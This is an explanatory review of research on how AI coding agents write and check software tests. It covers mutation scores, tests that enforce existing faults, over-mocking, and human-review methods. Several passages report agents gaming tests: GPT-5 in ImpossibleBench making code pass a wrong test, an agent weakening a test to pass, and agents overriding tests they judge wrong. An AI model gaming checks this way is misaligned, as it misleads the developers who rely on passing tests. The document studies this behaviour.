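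All four researchers work for Code Metal, which describes its business as "verifiable code translation". Its customers are largely in the defence industry, according to *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* (Fore, 2026). The finding that ordinary agents translate tests unreliably suits the company's business, but self-interest is less able to explain the finding that these agents write better tests than people.

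### Why the two scores differ

Both studies tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of models can't explain why the scores are so far apart. An important difference is that Pasternak and colleagues treated the existing code as correct. Every test had to pass on it, and every change to it counted as a fault.

The online shop's faulty line, `total > 50`, shows how this can affect a score. Suppose one agent reads that code and writes two tests, which expect the fee to be charged on an order of 50 and free shipping on an order of 51. Another agent reads the shop's rule and writes two tests that expect the fee at 49 and free shipping at 50.

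We can make four mutants of the faulty code. One changes ">" to ">=", one raises the threshold to 51, one reverses the comparison and one sets the fee to 0. We can make the same four mutants of the corrected code, except that the first changes ">=" to ">". As usual, a test counts only if it passes on the unmutated version of the code it is testing.

| | Mutants of the faulty code caught | Mutants of the corrected code caught |
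|---|---|---|
| Tests written from the code | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tests written from the rule | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The tests copied from the faulty code get a perfect score on it. One of the four mutants they catch, the change from ">" to ">=", is the correction the shop needs. The tests written from the rule get only half, because the test at 50, the only one of the four tests that reveals the fault, fails on the faulty code and is therefore left out of the calculation.

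A high score in the study by Pasternak and colleagues therefore shows that a suite detects changes to the code. That is useful, and because most of the code in a working project is correct, most of the expected results that an agent copies from it will be correct too. But the score doesn't measure whether the suite finds faults already in the code, and anchoring on the code makes the tests less likely to reveal them.

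This explains why a suite can have a high score and still pass a faulty program. It doesn't explain the low scores in TestSuiteBench, because GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved there even when it could copy results from the reference program. One likely reason is that the agents in TestSuiteBench, unlike those in the other study, couldn't read the source code, which shows where a program treats some inputs differently. An agent that sees a loop over several files is more likely to test the program with two files. Egashira and colleagues did not test this explanation by supplying the source code.

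The mutants also differ in how hard they are to detect. Swapping a plus for a minus can change many results at once, so even a carelessly written suite may detect it. TestSuiteBench selected faults that only one or a few of several hundred reference tests could detect.

Project size and reasoning effort also account for some of the gap. The median project in the study by Pasternak and colleagues has about 1,700 lines of code, compared with 7,000 in TestSuiteBench. On the study's largest projects, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.6% at high reasoning effort. In TestSuiteBench, it scored 37.7% at the default effort and 46.5% at the highest. The scores of 54.6% and 46.5% are much closer than the overall averages of 72.4% and 37.7%, although they still come from different programs and mutants.

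The claims that agents outscore people and that they miss half of the faults can both be true, because the studies compared agents with different standards. One used real human suites that caught 62.5% of the mutants, and the other used a suite that caught 100% by design.

### When is a mutation score informative?

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) checked whether mutation scores predict the detection of real faults. They used the same 318 Java methods and eleven models from 2025 as in their work on misleading code. The models wrote tests from the corrected version of each method. The researchers calculated the tests' mutation scores and checked whether the tests caught the real fault in the uncorrected version. This imitates a project whose code is correct at first and later develops a fault.

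Models with higher mutation scores also caught more of the real faults. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 is perfect, but it rests on only 13 data points from eleven models, two of which were run both with and without reasoning. Among suites from a single model, the relationship was weak. A team could therefore use mutation scores to choose between models, but the scores are a poor guide to which of one model's suites would catch more real faults.

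None of this held for code that was already faulty. Mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the current code, but a test that exposes a fault in that code fails, so Zhao, Zhou and Cohen consider the method inapplicable there. Coverage could still be measured, but it had little to do with whether the tests found the fault.

They also found almost no relationship between the number of tests and the mutation score, but in TestSuiteBench longer suites tended to do better. These results can both hold because each Java suite tested a single method, for which about ten tests may be plenty, while a suite for a whole application needs hundreds.

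*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the language-technology conference ACL, combines the two kinds of evidence. It gives agents a project's code and a description of a problem in it, then measures whether their tests reproduce the problem and whether they catch mutants. It covers 53 projects, but each task concerns a single issue and involves far fewer tests than a task in TestSuiteBench. Pasternak and colleagues cite it as evidence that tests can be superficial despite high coverage.

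### Test files in open-source projects

These studies asked agents for complete suites under controlled conditions. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared tests that agents and people had submitted to real open-source projects. They collected 179,732 files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's. They did not judge the tests by running them. A program read the Python files and counted certain patterns:

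| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions that check something specific | 88.1% | 85.7% |
| Assertions the program did not recognise | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| Zero as an input | 11.2% | 27.7% |
| A missing value as an input | 8.3% | 13.0% |
| An empty list or similar as an input | 8.1% | 15.0% |
| Signs of possible flakiness per file | 0.30 | 0.44 |

By these counts, agents' assertions were about as specific as people's, and agents tried zero, missing and empty inputs more often. Agents' tests also used random numbers or read and wrote files more often (last row). Both can make tests flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nobody has changed the code.

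These figures are less reliable than the size of the collection suggests. The program found assertions in only 29,353 of the agents' files (about 16%) and 1,730 of the people's (about 7%). Many Python projects use a testing tool called pytest, where an assertion is a line beginning with `assert`, and the program could not interpret these lines. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison of assertions.

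The input counts have a similar weakness. The program counted a zero only if it appeared directly in a function call, so it missed any zero that a programmer had first stored in a variable. The program also reported that neither group had tried a negative number. This is almost certainly a fault in the program, which looked for −1 as a single value, whereas Python represents it as a minus sign applied to 1. Jhanglani and colleagues instead call it a blind spot in the tests.

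The flakiness figures count only risky patterns, such as reading a file, and a test with such a pattern may still be stable. The researchers planned to run a sample of the tests 100 times each to see which outcomes changed, but they report no results from this. The difference between 0.44 and 0.30 is therefore a reason to check agents' tests for flakiness, but it doesn't establish that more of them are flaky.

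Pasternak and colleagues also found that agents tried more edge cases than people, which gives the finding about inputs some support. Zero, a missing value and an empty list are worth testing in almost any program, so an agent can try them without knowing much about the software. The second file in ast-grep and the discounted return in the shop's points scheme are specific to those programs. Whoever writes the tests has to get such cases from the specification or from knowing how people use the program.

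## What do model-written tests do to a project over time?

A test stays in a project long after the session that produced it. If an agent mistakenly writes a test that requires the shop to charge a fee on an order of 50, that test could still be there next year, when nobody remembers where the expected value came from. The harm depends on how often models write such tests and on what happens when somebody corrects the code.

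### Wrong tests in three large projects

Charoosaei and colleagues followed model-written tests through the histories of three Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. They started with 145 pull requests that the projects had already merged, and worked as follows:

1. They made small changes to the functions in each pull request, such as swapping an arithmetic sign or altering a comparison. This produced 60,780 mutants.
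2. They discarded the mutants that the project's own tests caught, since developers would not have merged those changes.
3. They gave a model the correct and the faulty function, and up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. If it never succeeded, they dropped the mutant, because it might behave exactly like the original.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version. It wrote a test of the changed lines and had six turns to make it pass.
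5. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

Unlike tools that discard failing tests, the researchers also kept tests that still failed after six turns.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. One fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimiser (a routine that searches for the best value), so calling the function with its default settings raised an error, and Claude wrote a test that passes only if the call raises that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests checked for an error, but fault-enforcing tests were still at least 2.6 times as common as fault-revealing ones when the researchers left those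 out.

A tool that kept only passing tests would keep only the weak and fault-enforcing ones. Fault-enforcing tests would make up 11% of the suite in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas. The few fault-revealing tests in the table are the ones that still failed after Claude spent six turns trying to make them pass. A model that reported its first failure might have exposed more faults.

### How common would this be in practice?

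Every change in the study contained a fault that the project's tests had missed, so the 8% to 17% rates apply only to such changes, not to all of a project's model-written tests. Suppose 1 change in 20 has such a fault and the model writes one test per change. At the rates in the table, between 0.4% and 0.8% of all its tests would then enforce a fault. A project that merges thousands of changes a year would still collect dozens of these tests.

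The faults were also artificial. The researchers found that many of the fault-revealing tests had caught obvious, unrealistic faults, so Claude might reveal fewer real faults. A developer might also have noticed some of the faults that the tests enforced, such as a function that fails with its default settings.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. The researchers suspect that a stronger model might follow the faulty code even more closely, but they did not test one. They also didn't have people write tests by hand for the same faulty changes, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have done better.

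### Months later

To find out how long fault-enforcing tests last, the researchers put each test's original fault back into the code after every later pull request and ran the test with and without the fault. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still required the faulty behaviour at the end of the study period. The median follow-up was four to nine months, depending on the project. For nearly all the others, developers had rewritten the code, so the researchers could no longer insert the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault, after later changes made the faulty code crash.

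The high persistence figures mostly reflect how little of the affected code changed in those months. A test that asserts the wrong result will keep asserting it until somebody edits the test or changes the behaviour. The developers had no reason to do either, because the real projects never contained these faults.

A developer's own test failed on the fault at some later pull request in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In those cases, the suite would contain two contradictory tests, one that fails on the faulty code and one that fails on the correct code, which would at least make somebody look into the conflict.

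The researchers also simulated 246 histories in which faults accumulated. At each later pull request, they added one randomly chosen fault along with the test that enforced it, if one was available. By the end, the code contained 10 to 13 faults on average, and as many as 24. Generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them. The faults rarely exposed one another, since other faults caused a test to stop accepting its own fault in only 55 of 44,974 checks.

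The developers' suites detected between 14% and 30% of the accumulated faults. This is a minimum, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers could not tell which fault was responsible. Counting all of those cases would raise the range to between 34% and 57%. The researchers had also removed any faults the suites caught at the start, so the figures show how much the projects' later tests and changes helped, not how good the suites were overall. The researchers call the simulation a "deliberately adverse stress test".

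### When somebody corrects the fault

The study ends before anyone repairs the code. Suppose a customer complains about paying for shipping on an order of exactly 50, and the shop's manager asks an agent to fix it. The agent corrects the comparison, and the old test fails. The agent may then correct the test as well, undo the repair, or add a special case that makes the test pass but still charges customers for shipping.

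The complaint is good evidence that the test is wrong. But an agent that corrected the line while reorganising the checkout might have no information about the complaint, only that a test had passed for a year and failed after its change. A real regression would look the same. A person in the same position may have to go through recent changes to both the code and the tests, then find the original rule. Recording where each test's expected value came from would help.

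No experiment has measured what agents do with an old test that requires faulty behavior, but there is evidence that they wrongly change both code and tests. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 usually made the code pass a test with a wrong expected value. The agent that Andrew Ng describes in *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together* changed a test to make it easier to pass.

Agents also often decide that a test is wrong. Gil Zilberfeld, who teaches software testing, counted seven such decisions in a single build. *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?* (Zilberfeld, 2026) describes one case where the test was at fault. It was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, but it never ran the two at the same time. Zilberfeld learned of it only by asking Claude to search the build logs, because he normally checks only whether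 the tests pass. He calls this a bet rather than trust, since the agent could be wrong about the code, the original test or the replacement.

If a bad test keeps passing, an agent may leave it alone. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. This was one developer's trial with one planted hack, so other agents or projects could give different results. Still, it suggests that a team shouldn't expect agents to clean up its test suite unless asked.

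### Tests with stand-ins

A test may also miss a fault because it replaces part of the program. The shop's checkout uses a payment company to confirm that a customer's card is valid. A test can't charge a real card every time it runs, so programmers often use a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared response. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable. But if the payment company starts to require a postcode, the mock will still approve cards without one, and the test will pass even though real customers can't pay.

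Kent Beck has complained that models sometimes choose a mock when the real component would do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined how common mocks are in agents' tests, using 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. An agent was the author or a named co-author of 48,563 of those commits.

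| | Agents' commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all commits that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Share of those test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |
| The same share in a typical project with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |
| The same share in a typical project with 50 or more agent commits | 36% | 28% |

The last two rows matter most because they compare agents with other authors in the same projects. By the researchers' statistical measure, the difference is negligible in projects where agents do little of the work and small in projects where they do more. Some of the overall 10-point gap may therefore come from differences between projects.

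Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "fake" and "stub" in names in the code. When they checked 100 results by hand, 94 were right. The method doesn't show whether a test needed its mock, and "other commits" may include work by people who used AI without crediting it. The study supports the modest claim that agents use mocks somewhat more often in projects that rely on them heavily. It did not measure whether the greater use of mocks lets more faults through.

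### Field reports of passing tests and broken features

Several developers have described what happened when agents wrote both the code and the tests for a whole product. Their reports cover their own projects and have no comparison group, but they show faults that a study of single functions would miss.

Agents write every line of Swamp, an open-source tool built by a company of five people. Paul Stack, who is responsible for the product, says in a talk included in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* that the team deletes any pull request written by a person. Swamp has more than 12,000 unit tests, which check small pieces of the program separately. All of them pass, yet bugs still appear when the team prepares a release. That account is second-hand and comes from Martinelli's *Who Owns the Test Oracle?* (2026), a post on a consultant's website that names Claude as its author. According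 to the post's summary, Stack's explanation is that an agent's code and tests come from the same understanding of the requirement.

A shared misreading may not be the whole explanation. Stack says in his talk that the team catches regressions every day before a release. In the usual sense, a regression is something that worked before and then broke, so the original code can't have been based on a misreading of the requirement. The unit tests may instead have missed faults in how the pieces work together.

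The team finds these regressions with another set of tests. It copies the finished program to a repository separate from the source code and runs it as a user would. Some tests run a command and check the result against the command's stated purpose. Others try to break the program, for example by stopping it halfway through a task. A failure blocks the release until the team fixes it. The 12,000 unit tests did not stop the bugs, but the later tests caught at least some before they reached users. Stack gives no figures for how many bugs got past both sets of tests.

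Agents working on these failures have a standing rule to fix the code and never change the test. This prevents an agent from weakening a test to get a release out. It would be a bad rule for tests that copied their expected results from the code, because fixing a fault could make a test fail, and the agent would then have to restore the fault. Even for tests written from the user's point of view, somebody must be able to overrule a mistaken one.

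SAM's *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work* describes a similar problem in a platform for running coding agents. The developers merged eight pull requests with 828 passing tests and an automated review of each one. But the main feature, in which a user submits a task and an agent works on it, did not work at all. They attribute the failure to testing each component separately.

Testing the whole product doesn't help if nobody checks the right result. Christopher Meiklejohn had agents build Zabriskie, a social app for fans of live music, along with more than 150 end-to-end tests, which operate the app from the outside. When users said they were going to a show, the app was supposed to create a post telling their friends. In *The Structural Engineer's Other Job*, Meiklejohn (2026) reports that the app saved the reply and displayed a confirmation, but for some shows it failed to create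 the post and hid the error. The tests passed, and Meiklejohn had read the code and thought it looked right. He noticed the fault a few days later because the feed was quiet.

### When the suite becomes the problem

Two months later, Meiklejohn had trouble with the tests themselves. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, he explains that agents had written nearly all the tests, the sample data and the imaginary users, mostly while working on something else. For every pull request, the system had to build the app, create a new database, load the shared data and run the browser tests. No single change was especially risky, but each one depended on the same fragile setup. An agent that adds one test for its own feature has little reason to consider how much work the whole suite takes to run or repair.

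A large suite can also make the code harder to improve. Jenn Cooper of Forestwalk, whom Pike quotes, thinks unit tests at best keep each part of the code consistent and at worst make it harder to improve how the parts fit together, which she considers the agents' main weakness. Mocks are one possible cause. A test with a mock often checks which component the code calls and how, so a programmer who reorganises the components may have to rewrite the test too.

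## What could people write or check instead of every test?

A suite of thousands of model-written tests is too long for anyone to read, but people can settle what the tests should require in shorter ways. The shop's manager could approve a list of examples, state a general rule, or point to an old program that gets the fees right. The methods differ in what they ask of the person:

| Method | What a person supplies | What the machine does | What can still go wrong |
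|---|---|---|---|
| Approved examples | A verdict on each proposed input and result | Turns the approved examples into tests | The person approves a wrong result, or nobody proposes the case that matters |
| Properties | A rule that holds for every input | Tries thousands of inputs | The rule is too weak, or the inputs miss a rare value |
| Differential tests | A trusted older program and a list of intended changes | Runs both programs on the same inputs | The older program is wrong too |
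| Formal specification | A mathematical statement of the right behaviour | Checks a proof that the program satisfies it | The statement doesn't say what the person meant |
| Mutation-guided tests | A worry about what might break, and a review of the tests | Plants faults and writes tests that catch them | The current code is already wrong |

### Approving examples

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool in which a model proposes tests and a person accepts or rejects them. In the later version described by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, it works like this:

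1. A model writes several versions of a function, and several tests, from the same request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every version.
3. It picks the test that divides the versions most evenly and asks the person whether that test is right.
4. It discards the versions that conflict with the answer, and may then ask about another test.

If a versions pass a test and b versions fail it, the test's score is

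min(a, b) ÷ max(a, b)

Suppose a model writes five versions of the shop's shipping code. Three ship an order of 50 free, and two charge a fee. A test of that order scores 2/3, while a test of an order of 80, which all five versions pass, scores 0. TiCoder would therefore ask about the order of 50, and either answer would remove at least two versions. But if all five versions ignore discounts, a test of an order of 52 with a discount of 4 also scores 0, so TiCoder would put that question last. Because the method ranks tests by how much the versions disagree, it is poor at finding a misreading that they all share.

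Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 programmers. Each did three short Python tasks, with up to 15 minutes and a different assistant for each. In every task, the programmer had to find the one correct program among five candidates. The other four had faults that GPT-3.5 had made. One assistant displayed all five programs. The other two first had the programmer answer questions about two model-written tests, then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

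| What the programmer did first | Tasks done correctly | Average time | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judged whether each test was right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the expected result of each test | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load are statistically significant, but the other differences in correctness and time are not. With 15 attempts per assistant, the gap between 84% and 64% is about three tasks. On one task, everyone answered the questions about the tests correctly, but two of the people who had supplied results still chose a wrong program.

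The researchers also ran TiCoder on two sets of programming exercises, with the reference solution answering in place of a person. On one set, GPT-4's first program was correct 67% of the time. TiCoder's top choice was correct 82% of the time after one yes-or-no answer and 84% after five. The 82% and 84% are upper limits because the reference solution never makes a mistake. The models tested are now several generations old, and current ones would need less help with exercises of this size.

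Approved Scenarios, a method that Ivett Ördög advocates, applies the same idea to a whole application. According to Böckeler's *TDD inside the agent loop*, the team builds a test runner that displays each scenario in a form that suits the application. A person checks a scenario thoroughly and then freezes it. If a later change produces a different result, the person has to approve the scenario again.

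*Approved Fixtures*, which describes a closely related method, recommends putting each input and its expected output in a short file. One piece of test code reads all the files, so a person checks that code once and afterwards reviews only the files. For the shop, a file might contain "order 52, discount 4, fee 5". The test code also rewrites the files with the program's actual results so that a reviewer can see what has changed. This saves typing, but the proposed result then comes from the code being tested. If the program wrongly writes a fee of 5 in the file for an order of 50 and the reviewer accepts it, the reviewer has approved a fault-enforcing test.

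### Can people spot a mistake in a table?

Vaccari (2026), in *A Harness for Behaviour*, a set of slides from a talk, credits Ördög and proposes that most tests should be rows in a table. The model builds the test runner and drafts the table, and a person checks it and adds rows. One reason is that people can easily see when an agent has changed a table. Among his illustrations is a shipping rule, "Premium customers get free shipping for large orders except for oversized items". The rows of its table cover five cases, with these fees:

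| Type of order | Total of €40 | Total of €120 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard customer, nothing oversized | €6.99 | Free |
| Premium customer, nothing oversized | Free | No example |
| Premium customer, with an oversized item | €14.99 | €14.99 |

The examples are far easier to read than test code, but they don't match the sentence. In them, a standard customer with a large order gets free shipping, and so does a premium customer with a small one. They leave out the only case where the sentence allows free shipping, which is a premium customer's large order with nothing oversized. Since no example has an order between €40 and €120, a program could set the threshold almost anywhere in that range and still match the examples.

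Another slide has a rule for restocking. When stock falls below a safe level, the shop should order enough to reach twice that level. With a safe level of 10 and 9 items left, the shop needs 11 more, but the table requires an order of 20. Five of the six rows in which stock falls below the safe level contradict the rule.

No real shop depended on these teaching examples, but they show why quick approval is risky. Every row looks plausible by itself, and a reader finds the mistakes only by doing the calculation or comparing the rows with the sentence.

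### Rules that hold for every input

A person can write a property, which is a statement that should be true for any input, and a tool such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates inputs that might break it. When one does, the tool looks for the simplest input that still fails (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Verification*). *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) lists some properties that apply to almost any software. For example, encoding a value and then decoding it should return the original, and retrying an operation repeatedly should have the same effect as retrying it once.

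The shop could use properties of very different strength. Here is how they would do against two faulty programs, one that has ">" where it needs ">=" and one that ignores discounts:

| Property | ">" instead of ">=" | Ignores discounts |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is always 0 or 5 | Not caught | Not caught |
| Adding an item never raises the fee | Not caught | Not caught |
| Customers who pay the same for their goods pay the same fee | Not caught | Caught |
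| The fee is 0 exactly when the customer pays at least 50 | Caught, if the tool tries 50 | Caught |

The third property doesn't use the number 50. A tool would soon find that an order of 48 is charged a fee, while an order of 52 with a discount of 4 is not. The tool can find this pair without anyone thinking of it first, but a person has to decide that the fee should depend on the amount paid.

The last property is the strongest, but it almost repeats the code, so a person who forgets the "or more" will make the same mistake in the property. It also catches the mistake only if the tool tries an order of exactly 50. If the tool picked totals from 0.00 to 100.00 with equal probability, it would have only about a 10% chance of trying 50 in 1,000 attempts. A single example at 50 is a more reliable way to check that case.

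Osmani points out that generated inputs are useful because they don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code. But the property they are used to check can share that bias if an agent writes it too. If the code wrongly ignores discounts, the property may ignore them as well, and the code will then pass on thousands of generated orders. Luu also found that agents tend to use property-based testing superficially.

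### Comparison with an older program

In a differential test, the expected results come from a program that people already trust. Osmani recommends running the old and new versions on random inputs or a sample of real traffic, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as spacing, and keeping a list of changes people have approved.

Nobody has to write down expected results, which is why the method suited the projects that rebuilt an existing program. A person does have to decide which changes go on the approved list. Suppose the shop's old checkout has the ">" fault and the new one doesn't. The comparison will show a difference on orders of exactly 50. An agent told to remove every difference would put the fault back, so somebody has to check the rule and add the change to the list. If both versions have the fault, the comparison won't reveal it.

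### Proofs

Tests and properties try some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. A person or a model first states the required behaviour as a mathematical proposition. For the shop, with paid(o) as the amount the customer pays for order o, it might be:

For every order o, fee(o) = 0 if paid(o) ≥ 50, and fee(o) = 5 if paid(o) < 50.

A model then writes a proof that the program satisfies the proposition, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. If the proof passes and the proposition is right, no order can have the wrong fee. But a model could prove the faulty program correct if somebody wrote ">" for "≥" and "≤" for "<" in the proposition, or defined paid(o) as the price before discounts.

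In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Niko Matsakis (2026) expects programmers to use proof tools much more, since models have become good at writing proofs. But he asks who will write the propositions to be proved. His example comes from his work at Amazon, where he is measuring which software libraries the company's groups of servers rely on. A group that uses an outdated feature must count exactly once towards every feature that has replaced it, whether directly or through a chain of replacements. The idea is simple, but writing it as a formula is tedious. Matsakis thinks people will ask an agent to write the formula, and he would trust the agent to get this one right.

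His trust may be justified, but he reports no measurements of how often an agent's proposition matches what the person meant. The proof checker can't detect a mismatch, since it only checks the program against the proposition. A manager who can confirm that an order of 50 ships free may not be able to read the formula, so the person best placed to catch the mistake might miss it.

Matsakis points out other limits. Some requirements are hard to state mathematically, such as "the warning must be prominent". A proof takes computing time, and developers may have to wait for it, which is worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse. Early in a project, people may not have decided the details that a proposition needs.

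For requirements like these, he built a small tool called Habeas Codicem. People write requirements in ordinary language, and for each one an agent must write a file that explains why the software meets it and lists the functions and tests the explanation relies on. An automatic check fails if a file is missing or if a listed function or test has changed. In the shop, editing the fee calculation would make the check fail, and an agent would have to reconsider whether orders of 50 still ship free.

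The tool leaves a record that another agent or a person can examine later, including which tests belong to which rule, but it can't check whether an explanation is sound. The agents also have instructions to ask a person before they edit a requirement.

### Tests aimed at a particular worry

Meta has used mutants to decide which tests a model should write. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH, which starts from a concern in ordinary language. They used privacy faults that Meta's developers had found in the past. The system then follows these steps:

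1. A model writes a copy of the code with a similar fault.
2. ACH runs the existing tests and keeps the copy only if they all pass, which means that nobody would have noticed the fault.
3. The model judges whether the copy really behaves differently from the original.
4. It writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the copy, and ACH confirms that it does.
5. An engineer reviews the test like any other proposed change.

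The shop could give such a system the complaint "customers paid for shipping when they shouldn't have". The model might raise the free-shipping threshold to 60, find that all the existing tests still pass, and write a test that checks that an order of 55 ships free.

Between October and December 2024, Foster and colleagues used ACH with Llama 3.1 70B on 10,795 classes (units of code) from seven Meta platforms, including WhatsApp and Instagram. The model produced 4,660 copies that it judged to be truly different from the originals, and 571 tests that caught faults no earlier test had caught. Nearly half of those tests (277) ran no new lines of code, so a tool that aimed only for coverage would have discarded them.

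In a first trial, engineers accepted 27 of 30 tests. In larger sessions for Messenger and WhatsApp, they accepted 73% but judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy. They kept many of the other tests because they covered unusual cases or untested code. The 73% may be inflated because the researchers screened tests by hand before the first Messenger session. An engineer's decision to keep a test is also weaker evidence of its value than a fault the test later catches.

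*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) took a similar approach with two sets of small Java exercises. Its system prompts the model with the surviving mutants to get more tests. The resulting suites caught about 89% of the mutants in each set, more than suites from an established test-writing tool did. However, the system could not automatically repair about half of the tests that failed at first.

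Both systems treat the current code as correct, so they can write tests that enforce any fault it already contains. Only the engineer who reviews such a test can catch the fault, and to do that they have to know the rule the code breaks.

### How the Claude Code team divides the work

Anthropic's programmers combine several of these methods. Osmani reported in November 2026 that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. He recommends end-to-end tests above all, because an agent's code can pass tests of separate parts while the whole feature is broken. Agents can also work from a list of user-facing features and the expected result of each.

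Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Osmani and another colleague, follows a change through the process:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session.
2. After the change becomes a pull request, several agents look for bugs and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security.
3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person.
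4. Employees use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly turn off or undo a change that causes trouble.

The goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author. From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have undone about 20% more changes in total.

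This is encouraging for a product in heavy use, but Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers believe that agents can check their own work. The figures have no comparison group, and the tools and the mix of changes may have shifted over those months. Counting reversals misses faults that nobody notices or that the team fixes another way. The figures also cover the whole process, including the gradual release, so they can't isolate the effect of any one kind of test.

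Paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every AI reviewer in this process is the same model. In the developer's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. That number is worrying, but it comes from one developer's records, and there was no comparison set of changes that Claude reviewed twice. In Song's experiment, a second review by the same model also found errors that the first had missed.

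In InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. If so, they can't rely on their own knowledge of the program to judge whether it does what it should, and depend instead on the feature list, the tests and user complaints.

### Where the checking stops

Every method so far checks one thing against another. A test checks the code, and mutants check the test. A proof checks the code against a proposition, and a person may check the proposition against a sentence in the shop's rules. But that sentence can be wrong too. The manager may have said "50 or more" but meant "more than 50", or may never have considered discounts. Another test won't settle what the rule should be, because whoever writes the test would already need to know.

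The chain has to end with somebody who has the authority to decide. The manager has the final say on shipping fees because the manager sets them, despite being able to misspeak or change the rule next month. A model can list the undecided cases and describe what other shops do. It can also make the decision if the manager has delegated it, but the manager then has to accept the result.

Adding another layer is still worthwhile if it is easier to judge than the one below. Ten examples are easier to judge than 500 lines of code, but a formula that only a specialist can read may be harder to judge than the three lines of code it describes.

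Stating the same intention in two forms also helps. Vaccari's sentence and table contradict each other, so a reader who compares them learns that a decision is missing. Agreement between the two forms is weaker evidence that no decision is missing, especially if a model wrote the table from the sentence, because both may leave out the same case.

### Is approving a test as good as writing it?

The study by Fakhoury and colleagues offers some evidence in favor of examples. Programmers did much better when they judged examples first than when they went straight to the programs. Examples also helped them find the right input to check. Two of the programmers who saw only the programs wrote their own tests, but neither found an input that exposed the fault. The study did not include properties, tables or formulas, so it doesn't show how well people judge those compared with examples.

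Its results seem to favour asking people to approve a result over asking them to supply one, but one question suggests a different explanation. The task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it. When the answer was hidden, half of the participants wrote 3, which is the first gap inside the list.

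Approval did better here because the model had proposed the right answer. The researchers warn that if it had proposed 3, the people who would have written 3 themselves might well have approved it. On another task, everyone rejected a wrong proposal, but the mistake was fairly easy to recognise. Approval therefore protects against results that look wrong to people, but much less against mistakes they are inclined to make themselves.

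In daily work, the person is also likely to be in a hurry, whereas the participants judged two tests per task with a researcher present. Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied approved more changes without comment as their workload grew. A person who must approve 300 shipping examples in an afternoon probably won't calculate each fee.

Approving tests also doesn't replace choosing which cases to test. In both versions of TiCoder's questions, the model chose the inputs, so the study did not compare approving a test with writing a whole one. The experiment planned in *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) won't make this comparison either. All its participants will delete or regenerate model-written tests before the model writes the code, and no comparison group will write its own tests.

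A simple precaution is to ask for the person's answer before showing the model's. The manager would see "order 52, discount 4" with an empty space for the fee. If the manager writes 5 and the model has 0, the difference reveals a misreading that the manager might otherwise have approved. If the manager also writes 0, the mistake goes unnoticed. Filling in an answer takes more effort than clicking "approve", so a team might reserve this check for cases where a wrong result would do the most harm.
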